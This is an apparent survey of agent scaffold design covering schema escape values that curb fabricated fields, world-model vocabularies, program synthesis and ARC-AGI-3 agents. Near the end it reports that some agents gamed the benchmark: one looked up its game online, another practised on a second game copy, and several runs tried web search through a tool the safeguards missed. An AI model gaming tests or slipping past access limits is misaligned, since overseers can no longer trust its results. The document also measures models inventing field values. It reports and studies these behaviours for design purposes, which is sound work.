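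Once an invented value is in a record, later agents may rely on it as much as on a real one. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked 12 models for market judgments that the data could not settle. The models committed to an answer in 24.5% of cases without a data panel, 37.6% with a real panel and 36.8% with a panel whose numbers were all false.

Automatic retries can turn an accurate record into a false one. Many software libraries return a rejected output to the model along with the validation error. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were shorter than the minimum, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3.

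### The earlier dispute about reasoning

Before anyone measured fabrication in this way, researchers argued about whether strict formats make models reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported a significant decline in reasoning under format restrictions in *Let Me Speak Freely?*.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied that the comparison was unfair. In one task, joining the last letters of four names, the prompt for the structured condition mentioned neither JSON nor the fields to fill in. With matching prompts, the same model scored 77% with an enforced format and 73% without. The same recorded prose answers scored 35% when read with a strict text pattern and 61% with a more flexible one. Kurt works for a company that sells structured generation, but he published the code for these tests.

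Later work mostly supports Kurt on the decoder and Tam and colleagues on the wider effect. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it in six open-weight models. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer recovered most of the loss. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, though one did much worse when the decoder enforced formats other than JSON.

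Nguyen and colleagues add a proof that explains when enforcement is safe. Hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed, and let Y* be the correct answer, written as T tokens. If the schema permits Y*, then

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*),

because each Z is at most 1. Removing wrong options can only make the right one more likely. If the schema excludes Y*, its probability falls to zero. For a call without a transcript, the correct sentiment value is "insufficient evidence". Adding that value to the list satisfies the condition of the proof, and leaving it out makes a correct answer impossible.

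The proof guarantees only that the correct answer does not become less likely. If a model already gives the escape value almost no probability, permitting that value will change little, as Usman saw in the five open-weight models.

### The same problem in older dialogue systems

Designers of dialogue systems had already run into the problem of an escape value that the software seldom uses. These systems sort each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or transferring money. Users also make requests that fit none of these intents, and a classifier without an escape value will assign those to the wrong one.

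Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a test with 150 intents and 1,200 requests that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They tried three ways to detect these requests: adding a 151st class for them, rejecting any request the classifier was unsure about, and screening requests first with a separate classifier.

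In tests by Larson and colleagues, the language model BERT sorted about 96% of ordinary requests correctly. But it caught only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests when its training data included 100 of them, and 59.2% when it included 250. The system that was best at catching out-of-scope requests caught only 66% of them, and it was less accurate than BERT on ordinary ones (90.9%). High accuracy on ordinary cases is therefore no evidence that a system will use its escape value. Larson and colleagues also note that an unnecessary "I didn't understand" leads the user to try again, while a wrong match produces an irrelevant answer.

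### A support-ticket schema, field by field

Suppose an agent reads a support call and fills in a ticket that other programs will use for refunds and monthly statistics. A first draft of the schema might require a sentiment, at least one complaint, a representative quote, an issue type, a refund amount and an order number. The version below allows for missing evidence.

| Field | Permitted values | Evidence or check |
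|---|---|---|
| Ticket number, channel, priority | Copied by the scaffold | Customer database |
| Transcript status | Complete, partial or absent, set by the scaffold | Length of the recording |
| Notes | Free text, before the fields that need judgment | None |
| Sentiment | Satisfied, neutral, frustrated, insufficient evidence | Transcript line numbers |
| Issue type | Fixed list, "other", insufficient evidence | Transcript line numbers |
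| Complaints | List with no minimum length | One line number per complaint |
| Quote | Start and end position, or null | A program copies the words |
| Refund requested | Amount, or null | Transcript line number |
| Order number | One of the customer's orders, or null | Order database |

The scaffold fills in every field whose value it already has, since a model can only introduce errors there. The transcript status is the most important of these fields. Without it, a null refund could mean either that the customer didn't ask for money or that nobody knows whether they did. The amount 0 should not stand for either case, because later programs will include it in averages.

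Sentiment and issue type are closed lists because someone will count the values, but this means a model can't add a caveat to its choice. Both fields therefore need a value such as "unclear" for cases the model can't judge. "Other" on the issue list has a different use, which is to record a clear problem that isn't listed.

The notes field comes first so that the model can reason before it chooses a value. In Lin's classification task, adding a notes field before the label raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points for models with room to improve, although the task had only 48 items.

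The complaints list has no minimum length, so an empty list is a valid answer. The quote field should hold a pointer to the transcript instead of free text. When the field was free text, GPT-5.5 honestly wrote "no quote available", but a program that counts filled quote fields would count that as a quote. With a pointer, a program can copy the exact words from the transcript, so the model can't invent a quote.

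Gurram's experiment shows that the order number needs more than a type check. A program can compare it with the customer's orders before the agent issues a refund. That would catch an order number that belongs to someone else, but not a mix-up between two of the customer's orders.

Pointers make a value easier to check, but they don't establish that the evidence supports it. In *Padding to k*, a check that each entry occurs in the document would have passed about half of the false entries. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that uses code to check whether an answer's main values appear in the tool outputs. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%, but a stronger model also supervised the agent's steps, so the code accounts for only part of the improvement. A total computed correctly from half a table would still pass these checks, which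 is another reason to record whether the source was complete.

When a ticket contains no usable information, letting the agent replace the whole record is simpler than having it mark each field separately. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one commenter recommends a schema that accepts either the normal record or a short "insufficient_info" record. Claude Opus 4.8 came up with much the same solution on its own.

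### Testing the escape value before relying on it

The designer can build a test from a few hundred real tickets whose transcripts are complete. Each ticket goes through the system three times: intact, with the transcript removed, and with half of it removed. The test should use the same decoder and retry rules as the live system, and should count four things separately for each field:

- invented values when the evidence is gone
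- escape values when the evidence is gone
- escape values when the evidence is present, which are false alarms
- outputs that break the format

The third count prevents a model from passing by always using the escape value. In PhantomFill's control test, all four closed models filled in every field correctly when the transcript was present, so their refusals depended on the evidence.

The scoring rules also need care, because a score that counts only filled fields would reward invented values. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark from February, distinguishes a field that is explicitly null from one that is absent from the output, and scores omissions and inventions as different errors. A separate benchmark from July, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), treats null and absent fields alike, but gives credit for a correct null and penalises an invented value.

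If a model fabricates nothing in 40 trials, its true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 9%. It takes roughly 300 trials without a fabrication to be confident that the rate is below 1%. Results also don't carry over between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a crowd's mood in 90% of trials but never invented a customer's words. Each new model or kind of ticket therefore needs its own test.

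In live use, the transcript status makes it easy to keep checking the sentiment field. If 8% of tickets have no transcript but only 2% have "insufficient evidence" as their sentiment, the agent has made up a sentiment for at least 6% of all tickets.

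## Choosing the vocabulary in which an agent models its environment

The vocabulary of an agent's world model, the program that predicts its environment, limits what the agent can learn, much as the fields in a form limit what it can report. The vocabulary covers objects, properties and conditions, such as a player, a position and whether a wall is in the way. If it can't refer to walls, the agent can't learn that walls block movement. Depending partly on the designer's choices, the agent may find that none of its rules fit, or it may settle on a wrong rule that matches everything it has seen so far.

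### Program synthesis and the counterexample loop

Program synthesis automatically constructs a program that satisfies a specification or a set of examples. The designer supplies a language of candidate programs, usually as a grammar that lists the permitted building blocks. A synthesizer searches that language for a program that fits, and a verifier checks the result.

Many systems use counterexamples to guide the search. The synthesizer only has to fit a short list of examples. If the verifier finds an input for which the program is wrong, it adds that input to the list and the synthesizer tries again. Hu, Breck and colleagues (2019), in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, use the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. A run might go like this:

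1. The list starts with the input (0, 1), for which the correct answer is 1.
2. The synthesizer proposes x + 1, which gives 1.
3. The verifier finds that x + 1 also gives 1 for (0, 0), where the correct answer is 0, and adds (0, 0) to the list.
4. After more rounds, the synthesizer proposes "if x > y then x, otherwise y", and the verifier finds no counterexample.

### When no program fits

Suppose the designer removes comparisons and "if" from the language, leaving only x, y, 0, 1 and addition. Every program then has the form ax + by + c, where a, b and c are whole numbers. The input (0, 0) forces c to be 0, (1, 0) forces a to be 1, and (0, 1) forces b to be 1. The program must therefore return 2 for (1, 1), where the correct answer is 1. So these four examples prove that none of the infinitely many programs in the language works.

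Researchers call a problem unrealizable when no program in the given language can solve it. A proof of this is useful to a designer because it shows that the language is too limited, so more examples or a longer search won't help. Hu and colleagues built a tool that looks for these proofs and tested it on 132 problems that they had made unsolvable by restricting the language. It succeeded on 59, while existing solvers ran out of time on those problems. The results depended heavily on the kind of restriction. The tool proved all 45 problems with missing constants unsolvable, but only one of the 30 in which the language allowed too few additions.

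No tool can succeed on every problem, because the general question is undecidable. Hu and colleagues also note that some languages can fit every finite set of examples and still contain no correct program. Suppose the program must double a number x, but the language has no addition or multiplication, only constants and tests such as "is x equal to 5?". For any list of examples, the synthesizer can write a program that returns 10 if x is 5, 16 if x is 8, and so on. This program fails on new numbers but passes every example, so no finite set of examples can prove that the language lacks a correct program.

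### How a misfit can disappear

A program can work around a missing distinction by using a table of special cases or by treating whatever it can't explain as noise.

*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007) studies a simulated robot gripper that stacks blocks, with realistic physics. Each rule in its model lists a few outcomes of an action with their probabilities, plus a deliberately broad "noise" outcome that covers everything else. In one illustrative rule, picking up a block from on top of another works 70% of the time, changes nothing 10% of the time and has some other outcome, counted as noise, the remaining 20%. A default rule covers situations that no other rule describes.

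The noise outcome is useful because a falling stack can land in a huge number of arrangements, and an agent doesn't need a separate rule for each. But noise can also hide a gap in the vocabulary. Pasula and colleagues point out that the usual terms for this task ("on", "clear" and "in hand") make it difficult to express that a block placed on a tall stack is likely to topple it. Without a concept of height, a learner would count those collapses as noise along with genuine accidents. The model might predict the right number of collapses overall, but the robot couldn't use it to work out which stacks to avoid.

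They therefore let the learner build new concepts from old ones. It can define height, for example, by counting the objects below a block. Their scoring method also discourages noise, since it rewards rules that make the observed outcomes likely and subtracts a small penalty for each term in a rule. These measures help only if the learner can construct the missing concept from what the robot records. If stacks fell because some blocks were wet and the robot had no record of moisture, the learner would still treat the collapses as noise.

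Modern agents usually write their world models in Python. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, explains that the language model writes a program that makes the predictions, so people can inspect and replay the program. Using Python makes it harder to prove that the vocabulary is missing something. A language model doesn't search all possible programs, so its failure to find one that works is only weak evidence that none exists. Python can also express almost any special case, such as "on step 37, don't move".

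The gap is visible even in Python in one situation, when the same recorded state and action lead to two different results. By the encoding argument, a deterministic program that reads only the recorded state and action must predict the same result both times.

### Why a larger vocabulary is not a complete remedy

If a designer includes every distinction that could matter, the larger vocabulary also permits more wrong programs that happen to fit the data.

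Suppose a rule uses three yes-or-no features to predict whether a move succeeds. There are eight possible situations, and an agent has tried five of them. The other three could each turn out either way, so 2³ = 8 rules fit the evidence, and seven are wrong. If the designer adds a fourth feature, the five observations cover only five of 16 situations, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules fit, and all but one are wrong.

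In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) define the potential for overfitting as the number of programs that fit the examples but violate the specification. They prove that enlarging the language can never reduce this number. They also prove that if a language can express every function on a finite set of inputs, every synthesizer has some problem it can't solve without seeing every input.

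Researchers tested five synthesis tools on 180 problems, using six languages of increasing size. Each problem was to find a statement that stays true each time a program's loop repeats. On one problem, the tool LoopInvGen found no answer in the smallest language, which had only equality tests. It succeeded after 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with comparisons such as "less than", but needed 88 rounds and 68 seconds with arbitrary integer arithmetic.

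Overfitting was only part of the reason for such slowdowns. When a larger language made LoopInvGen slower, the number of rounds rose in 27% of cases and stayed the same in 67%, which suggests that the larger search was usually the main cause. Padhi and colleagues reduced the problem by running several languages in parallel and accepting the first solution. All five tools then failed less often, and larger languages tended to help.

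In these tests a wrong program only wasted time, because the verifier could check each candidate against a complete specification. An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment has no such specification, so its verifier can only compare a program's predictions with what the agent has already observed. A program that overfits those observations will pass until the agent happens to try something whose result the program predicts incorrectly.

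### WorldCoder, which receives its symbols in advance

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) applies program synthesis to agents in small grid worlds. The designer describes each state as a set of objects. Every object has a name and a position, and some have extra fields, such as whether a door is open and whether it is locked. The agent sees the whole state, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

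WorldCoder stores each action with the state before it, the state after it and the reward. A language model receives some of these records and writes one Python function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. The program must meet two conditions:

- Its predictions match every stored record.
- According to the program, some sequence of actions leads from the start to a reward.

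The second condition makes the agent optimistic. If the task is to open a door with a key and the agent has never earned a reward, it may write a program in which touching the key earns one. It then tries to reach the key and learns from the result, even if the guess was wrong.

When a program fails to match some records, WorldCoder gives those records to the language model as counterexamples. In choosing which earlier program to revise, it favours those that match more records, but sometimes tries others in case a less accurate program is easier to fix. After 50 revisions it returns the best program so far, even if that program doesn't match every record.

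A designer might forget the field for whether a door is locked. If a door in the same position is locked in one episode and unlocked in another, and the records are otherwise identical, no program can match both. WorldCoder would use up its revisions and return an imperfect program, and the designer could notice the missing field by checking which records the program got wrong. But if the locked doors all happened to be in column 4, the model could write a rule that doors in column 4 don't open. The program would then fit every record until a later level put an unlocked door in that column.

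### OPINE-World, which builds its own symbols

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, extend this approach to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games introduced earlier. The agent receives only the screen and the reward, so it has to work out for itself what the objects are, how they behave and what the goal is. It keeps three kinds of record:

- written notes on objects, rules and possible goals, including guesses and unanswered questions
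- counts of how often each effect followed an action, grouped by object type and context
- a Python program that extracts objects from the screen, predicts what will happen next and plans actions

After each action, OPINE-World compares the new screen and reward with the program's prediction. If they differ, it abandons the rest of its plan. It may collect a few more related observations before a language model revises the program, including the part that identifies objects. The revised program must then match the whole recorded history. Because OPINE-World stores the original screens, it can reinterpret old events in its new vocabulary.

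A failed plan can also correct the agent's idea of the goal. In one game, the agent predicted that filling three cups would win the level. It filled all three at once and received no reward, so it recorded that this was not the winning condition.

### A missing condition, a wrong rule and a wrong object type

Courtis and colleagues distinguish three errors in a world model. The examples below follow their account of a simplified game in which a player moves around walls.

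| Error | Example | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | The rule for moving right ignores walls | The same action sometimes moves the player and sometimes doesn't | Add the condition "wall to the right" |
| Wrong rule | The rule considers walls but moves the player left | The effect is consistent, but the predicted position is wrong | Correct the calculation |
| Wrong object type | A movable block and a fixed wall share a type | The same action moves some objects of that type and not others | Split the type |

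The counts record only coarse effects, such as "horizontal position changed", so they can look orderly even when a rule has the wrong sign. OPINE-World must compare predicted and observed states exactly to find that error.

The counts are more useful for the other two errors, which initially look alike because both produce mixed results within one group. OPINE-World tests possible ways to divide the group and checks the revised program against the recorded history. The counts can also reveal a gap hidden by special cases. A program with enough special cases can match every past observation, but if they don't correspond to any recorded condition, the group's results will still be mixed.

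### Six successful moves and four failures

Suppose the player has tried to move right ten times, succeeding six times and staying put four times. OPINE-World measures how mixed these results are with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 when all outcomes are equally likely. It first adds one to the count of each outcome, so that a few matching observations don't look like certainty. With n observations and m possible outcomes, the formulas are:

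p = (count + 1) / (n + m)

η = −Σ p log p / log m

Here m is 2, so the probabilities are 7/12 and 5/12, and the entropy is about 0.98. The next step is to divide the attempts by whether there was a wall to the right.

| Group | Moved | Stayed | Probabilities used | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 | 4 | 7/12 and 5/12 | 0.980 |
| No wall to the right | 6 | 0 | 7/8 and 1/8 | 0.544 |
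| Wall to the right | 0 | 4 | 1/6 and 5/6 | 0.650 |

The average after the split, weighted by the number of attempts, is 0.6 × 0.544 + 0.4 × 0.650, or about 0.59. OPINE-World requires a reduction of at least 0.05, and this one is about 0.39. It also requires at least one of the new groups to have three or more observations, with at least 95% showing the same effect, and both groups meet that test.

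The entropy remains above zero after the split only because there are so few observations. With ten times as many in the same proportions, it would be about 0.14 with the split but 0.97 without it, because more data can't remove uncertainty caused by a missing condition.

High entropy alone doesn't prove that a condition is missing. A group with a single observation has an entropy of 0.92, almost as high as that of the mixed group of ten observations. To decide which groups to examine, OPINE-World therefore multiplies the entropy by the number of observations. The mixed group then scores 9.8 and the single observation 0.92.

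**Whether mixed results point to an error depends on whether the designer allows for chance.** In a deterministic world, they show that the agent has left something out or misidentified an object. If effects can be random, "moving right works 60% of the time" may be a complete and accurate rule, and the agent doesn't flag it as a possible error.

A probabilistic learner can still discover the wall if its vocabulary includes a term for it. Under the scoring method of Pasula and colleagues, ignoring their noise outcome, the split would raise the log-likelihood by about 6.7, while the penalty for each extra term would be only 0.5. The two kinds of learner differ mainly when no available condition explains the results. A deterministic learner then leaves an unexplained group that someone can investigate, while a probabilistic learner gives an answer that seems complete.

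The designer can often test for randomness by repeating the same action from the same state. If pushing against one wall fails every time, the 60% rule is wrong, since under that rule ten independent attempts would all fail only about 0.01% of the time. The same test works for agents that call tools. If a search service appears to succeed 60% of the time but identical calls always return the same result, the cause is probably some difference between the calls that the log doesn't record.

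In a game with dice, an agent that assumes the world is deterministic would search for conditions that don't exist, and it might seem to find some by accident. Three fair coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, so meeting a threshold of three matching observations is weak evidence where chance plays a part. Courtis and colleagues limit their claims to deterministic games and note that random environments would require a different method of checking.

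### Choices that remain with the designer

OPINE-World learns much of its vocabulary, but its designers still decided what counts as a mismatch and where the agent should look for an explanation.

The verifier compares the colour of each cell when the agent learns from the screen, and identity, position, visibility, rotation and internal pixels when the agent receives object records. A program that passes has matched these fields and the rewards, but it may still be wrong about anything the verifier doesn't compare.

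Some games show a timer that the agent can't predict exactly, so the program can have the verifier ignore it. The ignored area must be a continuous horizontal or vertical strip at most two cells wide, which stops a program from hiding large areas that it predicts badly. But if an ignored strip contained useful information, such as which key the player holds, the verifier would not detect a wrong prediction there.

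OPINE-World tries to split each mixed group using a fixed list of features, including an object's properties, the types of objects nearby and where on the object the agent clicked. The list leaves out position and raw pixels because they could produce splits that describe only one particular object. This guards against overfitting, but the automatic list will also miss a rule that depends on position.

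The vocabulary isn't completely closed, because the language model can propose other features by writing short Python functions. OPINE-World accepts at most 16 of these functions, each with up to 12 observed values, and tests whether they separate the mixed effects. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that they may underestimate how much entropy a new representation could remove, because the best representation may not be among the candidates.

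A program that matches the recorded history may still be wrong about an object the agent hasn't touched. Every few rounds, a separate language model reviews the program for overly specific constants, missing interactions and unjustified generalizations. The software also blocks access to the file of past observations, so the program can't look up answers instead of predicting them. These checks make special cases less likely, but only a new observation can test a prediction about a new state.

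Courtis and colleagues originally called the average entropy "ontology error", meaning error in the agent's set of concepts. They now treat it as a more general measure of uncertainty, since hidden information and badly identified objects can raise it too. It also doesn't measure progress, because a new level can raise it by introducing unfamiliar objects, and an agent can lower it by studying something irrelevant to winning.

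### What the experiments found

The main score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number a human takes. For each completed level, it divides the human's count by the agent's and squares the result, with a cap, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing.

On the 25 public games, OPINE-World scored 78.4 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.3 with GPT-5.5. The same models scored 1.5 and 0.5 on their own, and other scaffolds using GPT-5.5 scored between 22.2 and 63.7. The GPT-5.5 run cost about $17,300.

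To find out how much the counts contributed, Courtis and colleagues removed them from the Claude version, along with the guidance they gave the agent about what to explore. The score fell from 78.4 to 58.2, and the number of completed games from 20 to 12. The reduced version completed no level that the full version didn't.

They then looked more closely at nine games in which the two versions completed different numbers of levels.

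| Measure in the nine games | With counts | Without counts |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | 60 | 27 |
| Different effects discovered | 920 | 449 |
| Discovered effects included in the program | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Repeated action sequences | 6.0% | 14.4% |

Both versions could model nearly everything they discovered, so the reduced version's main problem was discovering less. In one game, it kept arranging shapes in slightly different ways without finding the interaction it needed. In another, it missed a mechanism that fired a projectile.

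The difference between 920 and 449 probably overstates the direct effect of the counts. Later levels introduce new mechanics, so an agent that gets further has more to discover. The nine games are also ones where the versions performed differently, and in several of the others the counts made no meaningful difference. The comparison across all 25 games is better evidence that the counts help, although it can't separate the benefit of better concepts from that of better exploration.

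Random exploration was a poor substitute for the counts. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0 and the version without counts scored 53.0. A version that replaced the counts with occasional moves towards a random object scored 39.5.

The written notes also helped. In five games with a cheaper setting of Claude, the average score was 55.8 with notes, 37.7 when the agent could keep only comments in its code, and 17.2 with neither. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each game was run only once per condition. An executable program has to commit to one rule, but notes give the agent somewhere to record ideas that aren't ready to become rules. For example, it can write that colour might matter, or that a gate once thought to stay open actually switches each time the player presses a plate.

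Courtis and colleagues also compared OPINE-World with WorldCoder on WorldCoder's own grid worlds, giving both systems the same language model and symbols. OPINE-World usually took a more direct route. In one task with a door and a key, its first attempt took 1.06 times the minimum number of actions, compared with 2.45 for WorldCoder. WorldCoder mastered a two-box puzzle in fewer episodes (12, compared with 16.7 for OPINE-World), but its planner ran out of time on some harder tasks. Since both systems received the necessary symbols, this comparison provides little evidence about the value of learning a vocabulary.

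### Strict object types in the code

Courtis and colleagues used one game to test organizing a world model by object type, with all the rules for doors in one place and all the rules for blocks in another. They gave every version of the model the same record of 757 actions, then measured how often each version predicted the next state exactly in situations it hadn't seen.

| How the code was organized | Exact predictions |
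|---|---|
| Flexible, guided by the counts | 83.9% |
| One large function for everything | 73.2% |
| Unrestricted, without the counts | 71.6% |
| Strictly by object type | 64.4% |

The strict version did worst on average. Many effects involved several objects at once, so they were hard to assign to a single type. The successful programs kept separate records for each object but computed many interactions in shared code. In some of the strict programs, the agent also chose the wrong types early, when it had little evidence, and these took a lot of work to repair.

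Each version was run only five times, and the strict version's results varied widely, so the exact ranking could change with more runs. The evidence about repairs is clearer for one kind of change, altering the direction in which doors slide. Adapting to it took an average of about 5 changed lines in the flexible programs, compared with 230 in the strict programs and 314 in those with one large function. The advantage was much smaller when later levels introduced new mechanics, which took about 108 changed lines in the flexible programs, 146 in the strict programs and 116 in those with one large function.

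## Deciding which procedures and roles to fix in advance

A designer who has settled an agent's fields and vocabulary still has to decide how much of its work to prescribe. The scaffold can require certain steps, such as testing every new rule against past observations, and it can divide the work among roles, such as programmer and reviewer. Or it can provide a goal and some tools and leave the rest to the model. A required check runs every time, even when the model would have skipped it. But it takes time and money, and it finds only the kind of error it was designed to find.

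Much of the controlled evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, because several researchers have run the same model on the same puzzle games with different scaffolds.

### What ARC-AGI-3 rewards

An ARC-AGI-3 game gives the player a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, up to seven actions and no instructions. The public set has 25 games with 183 levels in total, and the organisers hold back another 110 games for official tests and competitions. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, frontier AI systems scored below 1% (Rodionov, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, 2026).

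OPINE-World was tested on this score, which compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. Each level is weighted by its number, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first four levels, at human pace, scores 10/21, or about 48%. If it needs twice as many actions as people do, it scores 12%.

The score counts only moves made in the game, so an agent can reason, write programs and simulate moves for as long as its budget allows without losing points. This favours scaffolds that use a lot of computation to save a few moves, which may be a bad tradeoff in other work.

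### Stopping at the first wrong prediction

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, make a case for fixing a few checks and leaving the strategy open. (Schema is the name of their scaffold, which has nothing to do with the field descriptions discussed earlier.) The agent writes a program that predicts the next screen. It decides what to investigate, when to revise the program and which plan to try. The scaffold provides three services:

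- **Certification** replays every recorded action through the program and lists the wrong predictions. A program passes only if the list is empty.
- **Planning** searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a target chosen by the agent.
- **Verified execution** compares the program's prediction with the real screen after each action of a plan, and cancels the rest of the plan at the first mismatch.

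Schema scored 99.2 on the public games with Claude Fable 5, while the same model scored 58.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding scaffold. Zeng and colleagues changed one part of Schema at a time to find out which parts mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that had taken people the most actions.

| Version | Score | What happened in one game |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9 | |
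| No certification | 62.3 | A fix made on level 3 broke 15 of 16 correct predictions for level 1 |
| No planning | 59.2 | A program that passed all 252 checks still took 233 actions on a level, compared with 65 |
| Prose in place of a program | 58.8 | One level took 1,219 actions, compared with 279 |
| No verified execution | 52.4 | The agent returned to an empty refuelling station |

The refuelling station is in a game called LS20, where the player must rotate a symbol and carry it to a goal before running out of energy. Yellow stations refill the energy, but each works only once. The agent without verified execution assumed that it could reuse them and committed to a 43-action plan. The first action moved the player off a station. The program predicted that the station would still be there, but the real screen showed bare floor. The agent carried out the other 42 actions anyway, went back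 to the spent station and corrected the program only after running out of energy.

In this case, the record included both the program's definite prediction and the screen that contradicted it, which showed bare floor. The error continued because no step in the procedure compared the two until the plan was over. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a mismatch that should have interrupted the plan.

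The exact losses in the table are less certain. In the main evaluation, the full system averaged about 84.8 on the same ten games, 12 points above its score in this test. If ordinary variation between runs explains that gap, some of the smaller losses could be partly due to chance. The 58% figure is better evidence for verified execution, since it measures the behaviour the check is supposed to prevent.

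### Automatic repair and repair on request

Schema lets the agent decide when to revise its program. A stricter scaffold could require a repair after every wrong prediction. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by comparing four versions of Tycho, their agent for the same games, that differed in who maintained the program and when. Some versions included a builder, a second model that only wrote and repaired the program. All four used Claude Opus 4.8.

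| Who maintains the program | Score | Games completed | Next screens predicted correctly | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no program) | 79.07 | 19 | | $6,110 |
| The agent, if it wants to | 85.36 | 19 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| A builder, when the agent asks | 88.49 | 21 | 16.2% | $6,510 |
| A builder, automatically after errors | 83.07 | 18 | 88.1% | $9,020 |

Automatic repair produced far more accurate programs but a lower score than repair on request. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a program can predict every screen correctly and still contain the wrong goal. In the game SK48, the agent with a builder on request obtained an accurate simulator of a gripper and some blocks. But it had never completed a level, so it had no evidence of what the goal was. It guessed from the pictures at the edge of the screen, planned a route to each guess and completed no levels in 314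 actions. By the encoding argument, replaying old screens could not have corrected its guesses, because programs that assume different goals can predict the same screens until a level ends.

This explains the failure in SK48 but probably not the overall ranking. The version with automatic repair completed all eight levels of that game. Its programs also predicted 77.7% of level completions correctly, compared with 20.0% for programs built on request. The amount of repair work more likely explains the ranking. Automatic repair used about 50,300 model calls, nearly twice as many as repair on request, and five of its games ended at the call limit.

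The ranking may also be partly due to chance, since each version played each game once. When Lehmann and colleagues resampled the games, the 95% interval for the 5.4-point difference between the two kinds of repair ran from −6.7 to 16.4. So the experiment doesn't establish that automatic repair is worse, though it does show that a check can greatly improve the quantity it measures without improving the result the designer cares about.

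### Adding the requirements one at a time

Rodionov's first agent for these games combined an executable model, replay tests, repeated simplification and a plan executor that stopped at wrong predictions. It completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, but nobody could tell which parts had helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore built four versions, each with one more requirement than the last:

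- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of the game.
- **Program:** it must also maintain a runnable model, organised however it likes.
- **Simplification:** a script regularly asks it to replace special cases with general rules.
- **Verification:** the program must follow a fixed interface and reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and the agent receives tools to test this.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
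|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

A stronger model or more reasoning usually raised the score more than any change to the requirements did. The verification version scored highest in every row, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version, and in two rows it led the next-best version by less than two points.

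Requiring a program without a way to test it lowered the score in three of four cases. Maintaining a program that it doesn't test gives the agent extra work and little benefit. This result seems to conflict with the ablation of Schema, in which replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points, but Schema's program came with automatic checks and a planner, which made it more useful to the agent. In Rodionov's text version, the agent could also still write temporary scripts and only stopped having to maintain a program.

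The verification version also had a form of escape value. If the agent couldn't explain some visual detail, it could override that part of the predicted screen. The verifier then accepted the program but issued a warning, and the prompt described each override as a debt to be repaid. The agent could keep playing with an incomplete model, and there was still a record of what the model didn't explain.

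Each version played each game once, and the last step introduced the fixed interface, the tools and the exactness requirement together. Rodionov's results therefore support the whole package but can't show that replay testing alone produced the gain.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the code

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested how much a task-specific procedure helps by comparing a general agent with one whose prompts and control script were specific to ARC-AGI-3. The specific version organised observations by level and attempt, required a written model of the game, and had the script handle restarts. It contained no extra rules or solutions. The general agent had the information and tools to set up the same arrangements itself.

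The general versions mostly did worse than the specific one. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the better of the two general versions scored 34.9 and the specific one scored 53.2. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the strongest setting, the scores were 91.0 and 97.9, which narrowed the gap from 18 points to 7.

The task description already told the general agent to restart a level after a game over and to avoid restarting otherwise. When Rodionov had the script handle restarts instead of the model, scores rose by 2 to 11 points, closing 34–60% of the gap between the general and specific versions. Similarly, models using the people-search and car-listing tools followed a constraint more reliably when a program enforced it than when it appeared only in documentation.

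The fixed rule also prevents an agent from saving moves by restarting early when it realises an attempt is lost. At every setting, the versions that scored higher also used more tokens, so some of the improvement may come from additional reasoning rather than the procedure itself.

While developing the first agent, Rodionov found that versions with fewer constraints were more likely to use information that the test was meant to withhold. One run appears to have looked up a public record of its game online, and another started a second copy of the game to practise in. Rodionov blocked these routes and discarded the results. In the October study, 15 of 8,424 runs still tried to search the web through a tool that the safeguards did not cover. A designer who removes a prescribed procedure may therefore need tighter limits on what the agent can access.

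### What a full score cannot show

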